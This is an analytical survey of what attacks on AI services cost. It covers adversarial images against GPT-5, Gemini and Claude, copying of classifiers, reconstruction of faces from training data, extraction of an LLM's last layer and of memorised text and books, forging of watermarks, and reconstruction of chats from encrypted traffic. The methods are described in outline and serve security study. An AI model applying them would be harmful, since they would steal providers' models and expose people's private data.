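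Liu and colleagues point out that averaging query counts over successes alone favours weak attacks, because it leaves out the hard images on which those attacks fail. In one of their tests, with a cap of 300 queries per image, an older method called Bounce averaged 54 queries on the images where it succeeded, and their method averaged 66. But Bounce succeeded on only 21% of images, while their method succeeded on 83.5%. If every failure used all 300 queries, Bounce needed about 1,180 queries per success and their method about 125. Each success would then cost $1.77 with Bounce and $0.19 with their method.

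In their 2017 attack on a spam filter, Suya and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 queries but recorded a failure as 500 queries, the limit for the random guessing they used as a comparison. This overstated the number of queries their method used.

The query cap also affects how much each success costs. With a cap of 50, the attack by Liu and colleagues succeeded on 55% of images and needed about 64 queries per success, failures included. With a cap of 3,000, it succeeded on all of them, but the average rose to 180. An attacker who can use any photograph saves money by giving up early and trying another. Someone who needs to disguise one particular photograph can't switch, and may have to pay for far more queries than the average.

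Medians don't show how expensive these cases are. Liu and colleagues attacked CLIP, a large model that matches pictures with text, and had to raise the query cap to 40,000 before their attack succeeded on every image. The median was then 103 queries ($0.15), but the mean was 1,555 ($2.33).

The attack with the lower median query count can need more queries per success once failures are counted. Guo and colleagues tested a second version of their attack that changes broad patterns of light and colour instead of single pixels. When the goal was a chosen label, its median was 4,854 queries, compared with 7,038 for the pixel version. But it failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version never failed. Counting those failures, the second version needed about 10,400 queries per success ($15.54) and the pixel version 7,899 ($11.85).

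Averages over successes can also make a defence look weaker than it is. With a cap of 1,000 queries, successful attacks by Liu and colleagues averaged 131 queries on an ordinary ImageNet classifier and 191 on one trained to resist altered images, but the success rate fell from 97.5% to 48.5%. When the queries used in failed attacks are counted too, the number per success rose from about 157 to 1,250, an eightfold increase. The two classifiers also differ in design, so the training may not account for all of the increase.

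### Multimodal models in October 2026

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) measured how many queries it takes to attack three multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text. The attack alters one picture so that the model describes the contents of another, for example a dog when the picture shows a panda. They tested it on 100 pairs of pictures.

To find the parts of the picture that most influence the model's description, the attacker covers 40 areas one at a time with a grey patch and asks three questions about each version. One question about the original brings the total to 121 queries. The attacker then alters the picture on local hardware, using eight surrogate models and concentrating on the most influential areas. An automated judge compares the model's descriptions of the altered picture and the intended one, and counts the attack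 as a success if their similarity is at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Price per query | API bill per image | Success rate | API bill per success | Success at a threshold of 0.8 | API bill per success at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.00127 | $0.154 | 97% | $0.158 | 28% | $0.55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.00171 | $0.207 | 85% | $0.243 | 29% | $0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.00176 | $0.213 | 70% | $0.304 | 7% | $3.04 |

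The three models rank the same by cost per success as by cost per image, but the gaps are wider. Claude costs 3% more than Gemini per image and 25% more per success. With only 100 images per model, even the 25% difference is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates correspond to $0.23–$0.27 per success for Gemini and $0.27–$0.35 for Claude.

The cost per success depends more on the judge's threshold than on the price list. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 makes a success on Claude ten times as expensive, although the attacker pays the same total for the same pictures. The lower threshold agrees fairly well with human opinion. Three people judged 300 results from a related version of the attack and counted 77.7% as successes, compared with the automated judge's 79.3%. But someone who needs a close match to the intended description should expect to pay closer to the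 amount in the last column.

Cutting the number of queries to 61 per image lowered the success rate on Claude from 70% to 59%, but it also lowered the API bill per success from $0.30 to $0.18. An older method that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested sent about 800 queries per image, yet it succeeded on only 3% of images with GPT-5 and none with Claude. At the same price per query, that method would cost about $1 per image and $34 per success on GPT-5.

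### Pricing the attacker's own hardware

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested a version with no API bill. It sends the 121 questions to Qwen3-VL, a freely downloadable model that runs on the attacker's own machine. The finished pictures still fooled GPT-5, Gemini and Claude in 93%, 81% and 64% of cases, respectively. They list this version's cost as "Free (local)".

But the work for 100 pictures took 15.15 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), or about nine minutes per picture. That is $0.30 per picture at an assumed rate of $2 an hour, or $0.61 at $4. An attacker who already owns a suitable GPU would pay mainly for electricity.

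The version with paid queries also needs local hardware, because both versions use the surrogates to alter the pictures. Altering takes 6.35 minutes per picture. The free version therefore replaces an API bill of $0.15 to $0.21 with about 2.7 extra minutes of GPU time. The next table adds the GPU time to both versions, assuming the altering takes equally long in each and runs on one GPU.

| Model | Paid queries, GPU at $2 an hour | Local queries, GPU at $2 an hour | Paid queries, GPU at $4 an hour | Local queries, GPU at $4 an hour |
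|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.38 | $0.33 | $0.59 | $0.65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.49 | $0.37 | $0.74 | $0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.61 | $0.47 | $0.91 | $0.95 |

All costs are per success. When GPU time costs $2 an hour, the local version is cheaper for all three models, but only by cents. At $4 an hour it is slightly more expensive, because it needs more GPU time and fails more often. The two versions cost the same at a rate between $3 and $4 an hour, depending on the model.

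Counting GPU time also changes the comparison with simpler attacks. M-Attack, an earlier method that uses surrogates and sends no queries, takes 1.12 minutes per picture. It succeeded on 96% of pictures with GPT-5, so each success took about 1.2 minutes of computing, compared with almost ten for the local version of the newer attack. On Claude, M-Attack succeeded 9% of the time and the newer attack 64%, but computing time per success was similar, at about 12 and 14 minutes. The higher success rate is worth the extra computing if a particular picture has to work, but an attacker with many pictures to choose from might do just as well with M-Attack.

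Surrogates can also reduce the number of queries without eliminating them. In the 2023 review by Suya and colleagues, an attack that saw the target's full scores averaged 2,317 queries per image. The average fell to 117 when the reviewers first prepared each image on four surrogates and sent further queries only if it did not already fool the target. Both versions always succeeded. At Google's price, this saves $3.30 per image, enough to rent a $4-an-hour machine for about 50 minutes.

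Researchers often compare surrogate attacks after an equal number of steps, even though some attacks take much longer per step. The same review compared two methods this way, and the slower one performed slightly better. When each had 30 minutes per batch of images, the faster one completed about twice as many steps and performed better.

An attacker also cannot easily tell when to stop computing. In the reviewers' tests, the altered images fooled the surrogates almost at once, but success against the real target kept rising long afterwards. Against a target trained to resist attacks, success peaked after about ten steps, and further computing was wasted. Sending the target a few queries would help the attacker decide when to stop, but the attack would then no longer be query-free.

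### Checking and development

Researchers also have to check an attack's results, and they seldom include that cost in the price per image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy list it separately, at $0.0175 per picture for tests on all three models. The cost is this low because software judges the results, and human judges are more expensive. *SCOOTER* (2025), a method for testing whether people notice that an image has been altered, puts the cost of one study at about £215, or $293. Having the language model GPT-4o rate 2,966 images instead would cost about $4.90. Attacking that many images on Google's service, at 19 queries each, would cost about $85, less than a third of the price of the human study. A criminal can skip the study but then risks people noticing the change.

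Failed designs and trial runs can cost even more. *FlipJev* (2026) describes attacks on Jev, a commercial model that answers set questions about a text. One set of searches for text that would change its answers about emails took 47,183 queries and cost $2.48. All the listed experiments together cost about $92. The $2.48 is a fair estimate for somebody who repeats those searches with a finished method, but the whole project, including development runs, cost about $136, or 55 times as much.

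Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used 132 GPU-hours, or $264 at $2 an hour, to compare nine versions of their attack and decide which questions to ask about each picture. The chosen version accounted for $30 of that. Later attackers can avoid most of these costs if the researchers publish their code, as Guo and colleagues did for an attack that takes fewer than 20 lines.

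## Experiments that price the copying of a classifier or its training data

An attacker who copies a model can use the copy without paying the provider again. Published prices for copying a classifier, or for learning something about its training data, range from three cents to about $2,400. The price depends mostly on how much each answer reveals and on what the attacker has before the first query.

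### Solving for the parameters

The attacks that need the fewest queries recover a model's parameters with algebra. Suppose a lender's logistic regression takes two inputs, income and debt, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and returns its confidence *p* that the applicant will repay. The attacker sends 0 for both inputs and receives 0.119. The logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) is −2, which must be the model's constant, since both weights are multiplied by 0. An applicant with income 1 and debt 0 gets 0.731, which converts to 1, so the weight for income is 3. An applicant with income 0 and debt 1 gets 0.047, which converts to −3, so the weight for debt is −1, and the attacker has the whole model after three queries.

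Tramèr and colleagues did this to larger models they had trained in their own Amazon accounts, and used a different method to copy decision trees on BigML. The table shows how many queries they needed and the cost at 2016 prices.

| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Incomes of adults | 1,485 | $0.15 |
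| BigML | Decision tree | Credit applicants | 1,150 | $0.12–$5.75 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey about steak | 4,013 | $0.40–$20.07 |

All four copies gave the same answers as the originals on every input the researchers tested. The BigML figures are minimums, because model owners there can charge more.

The 650 queries for the digits model match its number of parameters. The model has 64 inputs and ten possible labels, and each label has 64 weights and a constant, which makes 10 × 65 parameters. Fewer queries might have been enough, since each answer contains ten confidence values. In a test on another model with 530 parameters, 265 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.98% of inputs. But the 650 queries cost only seven cents, so halving their number would save little.

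The income model took more queries to copy because Amazon sorts numbers into ranges before its model uses them, and the attacker has to find where each range begins and ends. This step can account for nearly all the queries. A model with two inputs took 278 queries on Amazon but would have needed only three without the ranges.

An attacker copies a decision tree by finding its branches, since the tree has no equations to solve. The tree applies a series of tests to each input and gives the same answer to every input that ends up on the same branch. The attacker changes one feature of the input at a time and watches for a change in the confidence value, which shows that the input has moved to another branch. BigML also accepted queries with some features left blank, which let the attacker explore the tree from the top down. For the largest tree in the study, with 318 end points, this reduced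 the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. At BigML's highest price, the bill would have fallen from $505 to $148.

The number of queries needed to copy a model does not depend on how much data the provider used to train it. A logistic regression trained on ten million loan records costs no more to copy than one trained on a thousand, if both have the same inputs. The largest two-label logistic regression that Tramèr and colleagues copied in local tests took 113 queries, which would cost less than six cents at Google's minimum price.

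The cost rises with the size of the model. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, and the copy matched the original on 99.96% of test inputs. Those queries would cost $1.11 at Amazon's price. If the same ratio held for an image classifier with 60 million parameters, an attacker would need 300 million queries, which would cost $30,000. Attackers who want the exact parameters of a large network may prefer to measure the electromagnetic emissions of the chip that runs it. Those who only want a model that behaves similarly can train one on the target's answers.

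### Copies for less than ten dollars

Chandrasekaran and colleagues calculated the cost of copying linear classifiers that return only a label. Their method keeps track of all the models that fit the answers so far and chooses each query to rule out as many of them as possible. Copying a classifier with 64 inputs took 900 queries, or $0.09 at Amazon's price. On inputs spread evenly in all directions, the copy would disagree with the original about three times in 100,000.

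With confidence values, the attacker could have solved for the same classifier in 65 queries, for less than a cent. Hiding the confidence values raises the cost of the attack about 14-fold, but only to nine cents.

The researchers also tested the attack against a provider that gives the wrong label at random 40% of the time. It then took 36,546 queries and cost $3.65. This defense would add $3.56 to the attacker's bill but ruin the service for honest customers. Both attacks ran on local models, so the prices are estimates of what Amazon would have charged.

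In *CloudLeak* (2020), Yu, Yang and colleagues attacked commercial image services. They started with a network that others had trained on a large collection of pictures, and retrained only its last layers on the target's answers. To learn more from each query, they altered their pictures to lie near the copy's border between two labels, where the target's answers reveal the most about its own border.

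| Target | Queries | Bill | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy | Accuracy of a copy made with unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 2,150 | $2.15 | 77.9% | 76.1% | 70.0% |
| Microsoft, flowers | 2,550 | $7.65 | 90.7% | 88.1% | 79.2% |
| Clarifai, explicit images | 1,500 | $1.80 | 92.1% | 91.6% | 76.1% |
| Face++, emotions | 2,000 | $1.00 | 72.1% | 70.8% | 58.1% |

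Yu and colleagues had trained the two Microsoft models themselves to stand in for a victim's models. The Clarifai and Face++ models were the companies' own products.

A smaller budget would have produced a much worse copy. For traffic signs, spending $0.43 produced a copy with 16% accuracy, while $1.29 raised accuracy to 67% and $2.15 to 76%. Yu and colleagues also list an earlier method that needed about 66,000 queries, which would cost between $66 and $198 at the rates they paid Microsoft.

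The accuracy figures measure how often the copy is right, but not how often it agrees with the original. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) call this agreement fidelity in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers. The traffic-sign model and its copy could agree on as many as 98% of pictures or as few as 54% and still have the accuracies in the table. Fidelity matters to someone who wants to find pictures that fool the original, while accuracy is enough for someone who only wants a free traffic-sign reader.

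Oliynyk and colleagues found that no measure of success appears in all 47 papers. They also found that at most 11 of the papers make the same assumptions about what the attacker knows, so comparing prices across papers is rarely fair.

In *CloudLeak*, a conference talk about the same experiments, Jin, Yu and Ho concluded that copying such models is "possible and cheap". But the bills cover only the queries. The attackers also used four graphics processors, networks that other people had trained, and pictures suited to each task. For the emotion model they had 4,900 photographs of 70 people, each photograph labelled with one of seven emotions. For the Clarifai model they had 1,500 pictures, half of them explicit. Because the pictures for both tasks already had usable labels, the attackers could have trained a model without sending any queries.

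### Copying without data

Some researchers assume that the attacker has no suitable pictures. In data-free extraction, the attacker trains a second network to generate pictures for which the copy and the target give different outputs, then trains the copy on the target's labels for those pictures. Most of the generated pictures look nothing like the target's usual input, and the attacker cannot tell which ones matter.

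Data-free attacks take far more queries. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) allowed 20 million for one on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. Those queries would cost $2,000 at Amazon's price for online predictions, about $5,000 at Oracle's 2026 price for image classification, and $22,498.50 at Google's price for labels if the attacker sent them all in one month. At ten queries a second, the default limit on Microsoft's face-recognition service, the attack would take 23 days.

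Oliynyk and colleagues warn against treating such a number as the cost of the attack. Researchers usually report a query budget, which is the most queries they were willing to send, and a copy may stop improving well before that limit. The bill for the data-free attack could therefore be too high. It also leaves out the attacker's own computing. The method took so much computing that Shafran and colleagues ran fewer tests with it than with the others.

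### Paying once and paying per person

An attacker can also use a face-recognition model to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. The attacker uses an image generator to produce artificial faces and searches for one that the model confidently identifies as a particular person. The attacker makes some of the queries only once but has to repeat the rest for each person.

*From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces both kinds of cost. The attacker sends 2,500 artificial faces to the target once and trains a surrogate model on the answers. The attacker then searches on the surrogate, without querying the target, and refines the best face with 1,000 queries to the target. The table compares this attack with two earlier methods, Mirror and RLBMI, at $0.001 per call, which Li and colleagues give as the low end of commercial prices.

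| Method | Queries sent once | Queries per person | Bill for one person | Bill for 50 people | Average per person for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2,500 | 1,000 | $3.50 | $52.50 | $1.05 |
| Mirror | 100,000 | 20,000 | $120 | $1,100 | $22 |
| RLBMI | 0 | 80,000 | $80 | $4,000 | $80 |

RLBMI is cheaper than Mirror for one person because it needs no preparation. Mirror is cheaper for two people, at $140 against $160, and costs about a quarter as much as RLBMI for 50. Mirror's cost per face depends on how many faces the attacker wants, falling from $120 for one to just over $20 each for a large number.

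The methods also differ in success rate. Li and colleagues used a separate recognition model to check the results. In one test, it identified the right person in 44% of the faces from their method, 24% of those from Mirror and 43% of those from RLBMI. If those rates held for 50 people, each success would cost $2.37, $90 and $187 respectively. Against another target, RLBMI had no successes, so its cost per success is undefined. Some RLBMI faces were also badly distorted even though the checking model accepted them, and a human judge might have counted fewer successes.

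The researchers had downloaded all of these target models, so nobody paid these amounts. The attacker also needs an image generator and a face-recognition model trained on other people, both of which Li and colleagues found online.

Tramèr and colleagues had found a more extreme trade-off in 2016, using a small model that recognised 40 people. Reconstructing a face by querying the model directly took about 20,600 queries. Copying the model first took 41,216 queries, after which the attacker could reconstruct all 40 faces without sending any more. At $0.001 a query, copying would cost $41 regardless of the number of faces, while direct querying would cost $21 for one face, about $41 for two and $824 for all 40. Copying the model also took ten hours of computing to solve the equations, which these prices exclude.

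### A bill that does not add up

In *LOGAN*, Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) priced an attack for determining whether a particular picture was used to train an image-generating model. The attacker collects the model's output and trains a local network to distinguish it from other pictures. If the model has memorised some of its training pictures, the local network tends to misclassify them as the model's output.

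Hayes and colleagues trained the local network in 50,000 steps, with 32 pictures from the target in each, for a total of 1.6 million queries. They assumed Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries after 1,000 free ones and reported a cost of $2,352. But the basic sum gives

(1,600,000 − 1,000) × $0.0015 = $2,398.50

which is $46.50 more. A shorter version of the attack, with 15,000 steps, has the same gap. The paper gives $672 and the sum gives $718.50.

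The researchers probably subtracted 1,000 free training steps instead of 1,000 free queries. A thousand steps contain 32,000 queries, and subtracting those gives exactly $2,352 and $672.

An error of 2% does not affect Hayes and colleagues' conclusion that the attack is cheap, and readers can find and correct it because the paper gives the number of queries, the price and the free allowance. The *CloudLeak* bills are harder to check. They work out to $1 per 1,000 queries for Microsoft's traffic-sign model and $3 per 1,000 for its flower model, although both ran on the same service, and Yu and colleagues do not explain the difference. Free allowances matter there too, since the 2,500 free queries that Clarifai offered in 2018 would have covered the whole $1.80 attack on its model.

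The estimated cost depends heavily on the price chosen. Hayes and colleagues used Google's price for labelling pictures because they had no price for generating them. At Oracle's 2026 price for classifying pictures, the same 1.6 million queries would cost about $400, and a service that generates pictures might charge far more than either price. Their 42-minute estimate for the attack also assumes that the target answers 640 queries a second. At ten a second, the attack would take almost two days.

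The cheaper version of the attack was also more accurate. For $2,398.50, the more expensive version correctly picked out 40% of the training pictures in a collection of faces, where guessing would find 10%. In a collection of eye scans, it found 22%, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. The cheaper version found 60% of the training faces for $718.50 and 81% of the training eye scans in 35,000 steps, which would cost $1,678.50. However, the attacker in the cheaper version already knew 30% of the training pictures and 30% of the pictures left out of training, and the dollar figures don't include the cost of obtaining that knowledge.

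### Copying or training from scratch

Shafran and colleagues make the same complaint about most research on copying models. They argue that the threat is "often exaggerated" because the attacker in these experiments already has pictures or texts much like the provider's training data. Collecting such examples is a large part of the cost of building a model. An attacker who has them could pay people to label them and then train a model without copying one.

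To test this, they gave an attacker a random share of the target's training examples, without the labels. The attacker had the target label them and trained a copy on those labels. The targets were the CIFAR-10 classifier and a language classifier that judges how two sentences relate, for example whether the first implies the second.

| Share of training examples the attacker has | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sentences |
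|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| 50% | 92.1% | 81.9% |
| The original model | 95.5% | 83.6% |

They then trained models on the same examples with the true labels, and these did as well as copies trained on the target's labels. When the target also returned its confidence in every label, the copy gained about four percentage points if the attacker had few examples, and nothing if the attacker had many. Copying did not make training noticeably faster. For an attacker with half the training data, extra queries with other pictures or texts added at most 1.4 percentage points for photographs and 0.6 for sentences.

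So in these tests the attacker mostly saved the cost of labelling. Shafran and colleagues express the cost of a data set as

cost = number of examples × (price per label + price of obtaining each example)

and put the cost of having people label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 photographs at $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon. They treat the photographs themselves as free, because anyone can collect such pictures from the internet. A data-free attack with 20 million queries is then cheaper than labelling only if each query costs less than $0.00012. Oracle charges about twice that for classifying an image.

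On the same figures, though, an attacker who has the photographs would save money by copying. At Google's price for labels, 60,000 queries cost $88.50, about 4% of what human labellers would charge, assuming that a service with the right ten categories exists at that price. Shafran and colleagues also calculate that an attacker with only 3,000 of the photographs could pay up to $0.80 per query and still break even. That comparison is too generous to the attacker, because the copy would be much worse than the original. Even with 10% of the training photographs, the copy was 16 percentage points less accurate.

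The objection is stronger when examples are expensive. Suppose a company builds a model from 10,000 medical scans that cost $50 each to obtain and $5 each for a doctor to label, for a total of $550,000. An attacker who has to obtain similar scans but gets the labels from the company's model still spends about $500,000, a saving of 9%, compared with 96% for the free photographs. Only an attacker who already has such scans, such as a hospital, saves most of the money.

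A data-free attack could in principle avoid the cost of the scans, and even $22,498.50 for queries would be small next to $550,000. But most of the evidence that copying works comes from tests on simple pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues found that 38 of the 47 papers they reviewed used CIFAR-10, and the next most common dataset was handwritten digits. An attack that needs 20 million queries for small photographs in ten categories may need many more for detailed scans.

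Copying can also be worth the money when free pictures are similar enough to the model's training pictures. Shafran and colleagues successfully copied the CIFAR-10 model by querying it with photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different categories. The attacker sent no more queries than the target had training examples, so the bill would be at most $88.50. Photographs of street numbers were too different to work.

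A provider can make copying harder by giving plausible but false answers to unfamiliar inputs. When Shafran and colleagues tried this, queries with unrelated pictures helped the attacker much less and sometimes made the copy worse. The provider's model also misclassified some genuine inputs as unfamiliar, so honest customers would get wrong answers more often. The method was less effective against attackers who queried the sentence model with ordinary text, because that text resembled the real input.

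The objection mostly does not apply to the simple models that Tramèr and colleagues copied, because the attacker sent random inputs and needed no examples, only a list of the input features and the values each can take. A lender may have spent years collecting the repayment records used to train its logistic regression, but a competitor can copy the model for a few cents if the lender lets outsiders query it and returns precise confidence values.

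Training a separate model also doesn't help an attacker who wants something specific to the original. A fraudster needs to know which payments a particular bank's filter lets through, and a filter trained on other data will make different mistakes. Someone who wants the faces in a training set can't recover them from a model trained on other people. For these attackers, the alternative to paying for queries may be bribing an employee or breaking into the provider's computers, and none of the studies estimates what either would cost.

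## Experiments that price extraction from language models

An attacker can copy a small classifier for a few cents because it has few parameters. A large language model has billions, and researchers have mostly priced attacks with more limited goals: recovering one layer of the parameters, extracting passages from the training data, working out the rule behind a watermark, or training a smaller model to imitate the original. They have also priced attacks that recover other users' conversations from encrypted traffic.

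### How billing by token changes the sum

Suppose an attacker asks a model to continue a text 100 times and receives 1,000 tokens each time. The 100,000 output tokens cost $4 at GPT-6.2 Astra's November 2026 price of $40 per million. But each request normally has to include the conversation so far, so the second request repeats 1,000 tokens, the third repeats 2,000, and the hundredth repeats 99,000. The repeated text adds up to 4.95 million input tokens, which cost $39.60 at $8 per million, about ten times as much as the output.

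With caching, OpenAI charges $0.40 for input it has recently processed, which removes most of this expense. The attacker pays the full price only for the newest 1,000 tokens in each request, so the input bill falls to less than $3.

The half-price batch rate doesn't help here, but an attacker who had chosen 10,000 questions in advance could use it. With 200 tokens per question and 1,000 per answer, the attack would cost $416 at the normal rate and $208 in a batch. Caching would save little because every question is different.

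### One layer of a production model

To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It calculates the scores in its last layer, by multiplying a short list of *h* numbers by a large table of parameters:

scores = **W** × (list of *h* numbers)

Here *h* is the model's width, or hidden dimension, and **W** has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A model might have a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

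*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can recover both *h* and **W** from the scores. In a toy model with a width of two, an attacker who has seen two independent lists of scores can write every later list as a multiple of the first plus a multiple of the second. In a model with a width of 2,048, the attacker needs 2,048 such lists. The attacker therefore sends random prompts, collects the scores and counts how many lists are independent. The count stops rising when it reaches *h*. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

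The same calculation yields the last layer, though not exactly. The attacker obtains **W** multiplied by an unknown table of *h* × *h* numbers.

OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, not a complete list of scores, but it let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. By raising four tokens at a time and comparing them with a fifth, the attacker learned four scores per query. For a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 50,000, extracting the last layer therefore takes about 2,048 × 50,000 ÷ 4, or 25.6 million, queries. Finding only the width takes about a million queries, because slightly more than 2,048 scores from each list are enough.

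| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the experiments, confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers did not extract the last layers of the three newer models. The $2,000 estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo in their abstract applies to the instruct version. The estimate for the chat version is four times as high.

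The babbage attack took up to 40 million queries but cost $12, because each query contained so few tokens. The same number of queries would cost about $42,500 at Google's price for image labels. On gpt-3.5-turbo, the interface added about seven tokens to every query, which raised the number of tokens per score from 0.5 to (2 + 7) ÷ 4 = 2.25. The attacker can reduce this overhead per score by making the model produce more tokens per query. With 100 output tokens, each score takes (1 + 100 + 7) ÷ 400 = 0.27 tokens.

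The money bought only a small part of each model. The last layer of Pythia-1.4B holds about 100 million of its 1.4 billion parameters, or 7%. In LLaMA 65B, a larger open model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the share is 0.4%. This layer can't generate text on its own, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. The $12 price for babbage's last layer therefore can't be scaled up to estimate the price of the whole model. The width is probably the most useful thing the attacker learns, because it gives a rough idea of the model's total size.

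After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. The researchers estimate that preventing users from adjusting scores and seeing probabilities in the same query would make the attack about ten times as expensive, raising the $2,000 estimate to $20,000. Removing score adjustment entirely would stop every version of the attack they tested, but some customers use that feature to control what the model writes.

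### Memorised text

Language models can reproduce some passages from their training data word for word. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, spent $200 on ChatGPT queries and recovered more than 10,000 such passages, at about two cents each. They counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched text in a large collection of public web data.

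The paper gives a price of $0.002 per 1,000 output tokens for a closely related model. At that price, $200 buys 100 million tokens, or about 10,000 tokens for every passage found. The same amount of output from GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $4,000. But the attack worked on only one of the production models tested, and OpenAI worked with the researchers to fix the weakness before publication.

The $200 doesn't include the cost of checking which outputs were real training data. To check them, Nasr and colleagues searched nine terabytes of text, which took three weeks on a rented machine with 176 processor cores. At an assumed $10 an hour, the machine would cost about $5,000, or 25 times the $200 spent on queries. The three weeks also covered tests on other models, and a more efficient program could have finished much sooner.

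An attacker who skips this step is left with text that is mostly not training data. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150. Their own collection contained only 70, so the $200 may have bought about twice as many passages as they counted.

Spending more would probably have recovered many more passages. The model had produced 93% of the recovered passages only once, which suggests that many others remained to be extracted. One statistical method gives a minimum of 1.5 million different extractable 50-token sequences, but the researchers consider this a very poor estimate. When they tested the method on an open model, its estimate stabilized only after 500 million extracted examples.

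The two-cent average is also for passages that the attacker could not choose. About 17% of the outputs checked for personal information contained some from the training data. Someone looking for one particular person's phone number might spend far more than $200 and never find it.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract particular books. They gave a model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. The table shows their results from August and September 2025 for the first Harry Potter novel.

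| Model | Requests to continue | Bill | Share of the book recovered | Bill per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% | $1.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% | $0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% | $0.03 |
| Grok 3 | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% | $0.12 |

The researchers used different settings for each model and mostly report the run that recovered the most text, so the table does not rank the models. The reported costs also leave out earlier trials and the work of getting each model to start reproducing text.

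Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less, and some failures were expensive. The attempt on *Frankenstein* with Grok 3 cost $77.12, nine times as much as the one on the Harry Potter novel, and the longest passage it recovered had only 275 words. The method is an impractical way to get a book to read, since a paperback costs far less than $119.97. The prices matter more in copyright cases, where courts may consider how easily a model reproduces a protected book.

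### The rule behind a watermark

Some developers have proposed marking a model's text so that software can recognise it later. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, usually in a different way after each group of preceding tokens. The model favours green tokens slightly, and a detector counts them. For a text of *L* tokens, if a share *γ* of the vocabulary is green, the detector calculates

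*z* = (green tokens − *γL*) / √(*Lγ*(1 − *γ*))

If half the vocabulary is green, a 400-token text without a watermark should contain about 200 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 10. A text with 250 has a *z* of 5, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, estimated which tokens were green without knowing the key. They collected 30,000 answers from a watermarked model and looked for tokens that appeared more often than in text from an ordinary model. An attacker could then use these estimates with a model on their own machine to write text with a forged watermark or rewrite marked text to remove it. Each attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, with a detector set to flag at most one ordinary text in 1,000.

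The estimated query cost is $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices. Most of the benefit came from the first 10,000 queries, which would cost about $14. The total query cost is fixed because the attacker needs no further queries to forge more texts. At an 80% success rate, the query cost per success is about five cents for 1,000 attempts and falls with more attempts. The attacker still pays for local computing.

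Jovanović and colleagues tested the attack on open Llama models, so nobody paid $42 to attack a commercial service. They knew of no language-model watermark in public use at the time. Each answer had at most 800 tokens, so the output for the same attack could cost up to $960 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices.

Later research has changed what an attacker might get for the same money. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) describes a method that outperformed an earlier attack under the same conditions. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes statistical tests for telling forged watermarks from genuine ones, so a forgery that passes the ordinary detector may still fail a second check.

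### Conversations from encrypted traffic

Most chat services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the data packets. In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this leak to reconstruct other users' conversations about medical and legal topics.

The attackers first used the same services as ordinary customers and recorded the traffic from each conversation. They then compared a victim's traffic with the recordings and used a local model to write an answer that would fit the packets. They used a second model, which they paid for by the token, to guess the victim's question.

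The researchers report a budget of $55 for 1,200 conversations, or less than five cents each. The recordings cost about $40 and the later API calls $15. The budget does not include the about 150 GPU hours that the attack also took.

| | API only | With GPU time at $2 an hour | With GPU time at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $55 | $355 | $655 |
| Per conversation | $0.05 | $0.30 | $0.55 |

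Both hourly rates are assumptions, but the GPU time costs more than the API calls at any rate above 37 cents an hour. The researchers' machine had two GPUs, so the GPU cost doubles if the 150 hours refer to the whole machine. They also used 80 GPU hours to run an open model in place of the service in some of their tests. A real attacker would pay to query the service instead.

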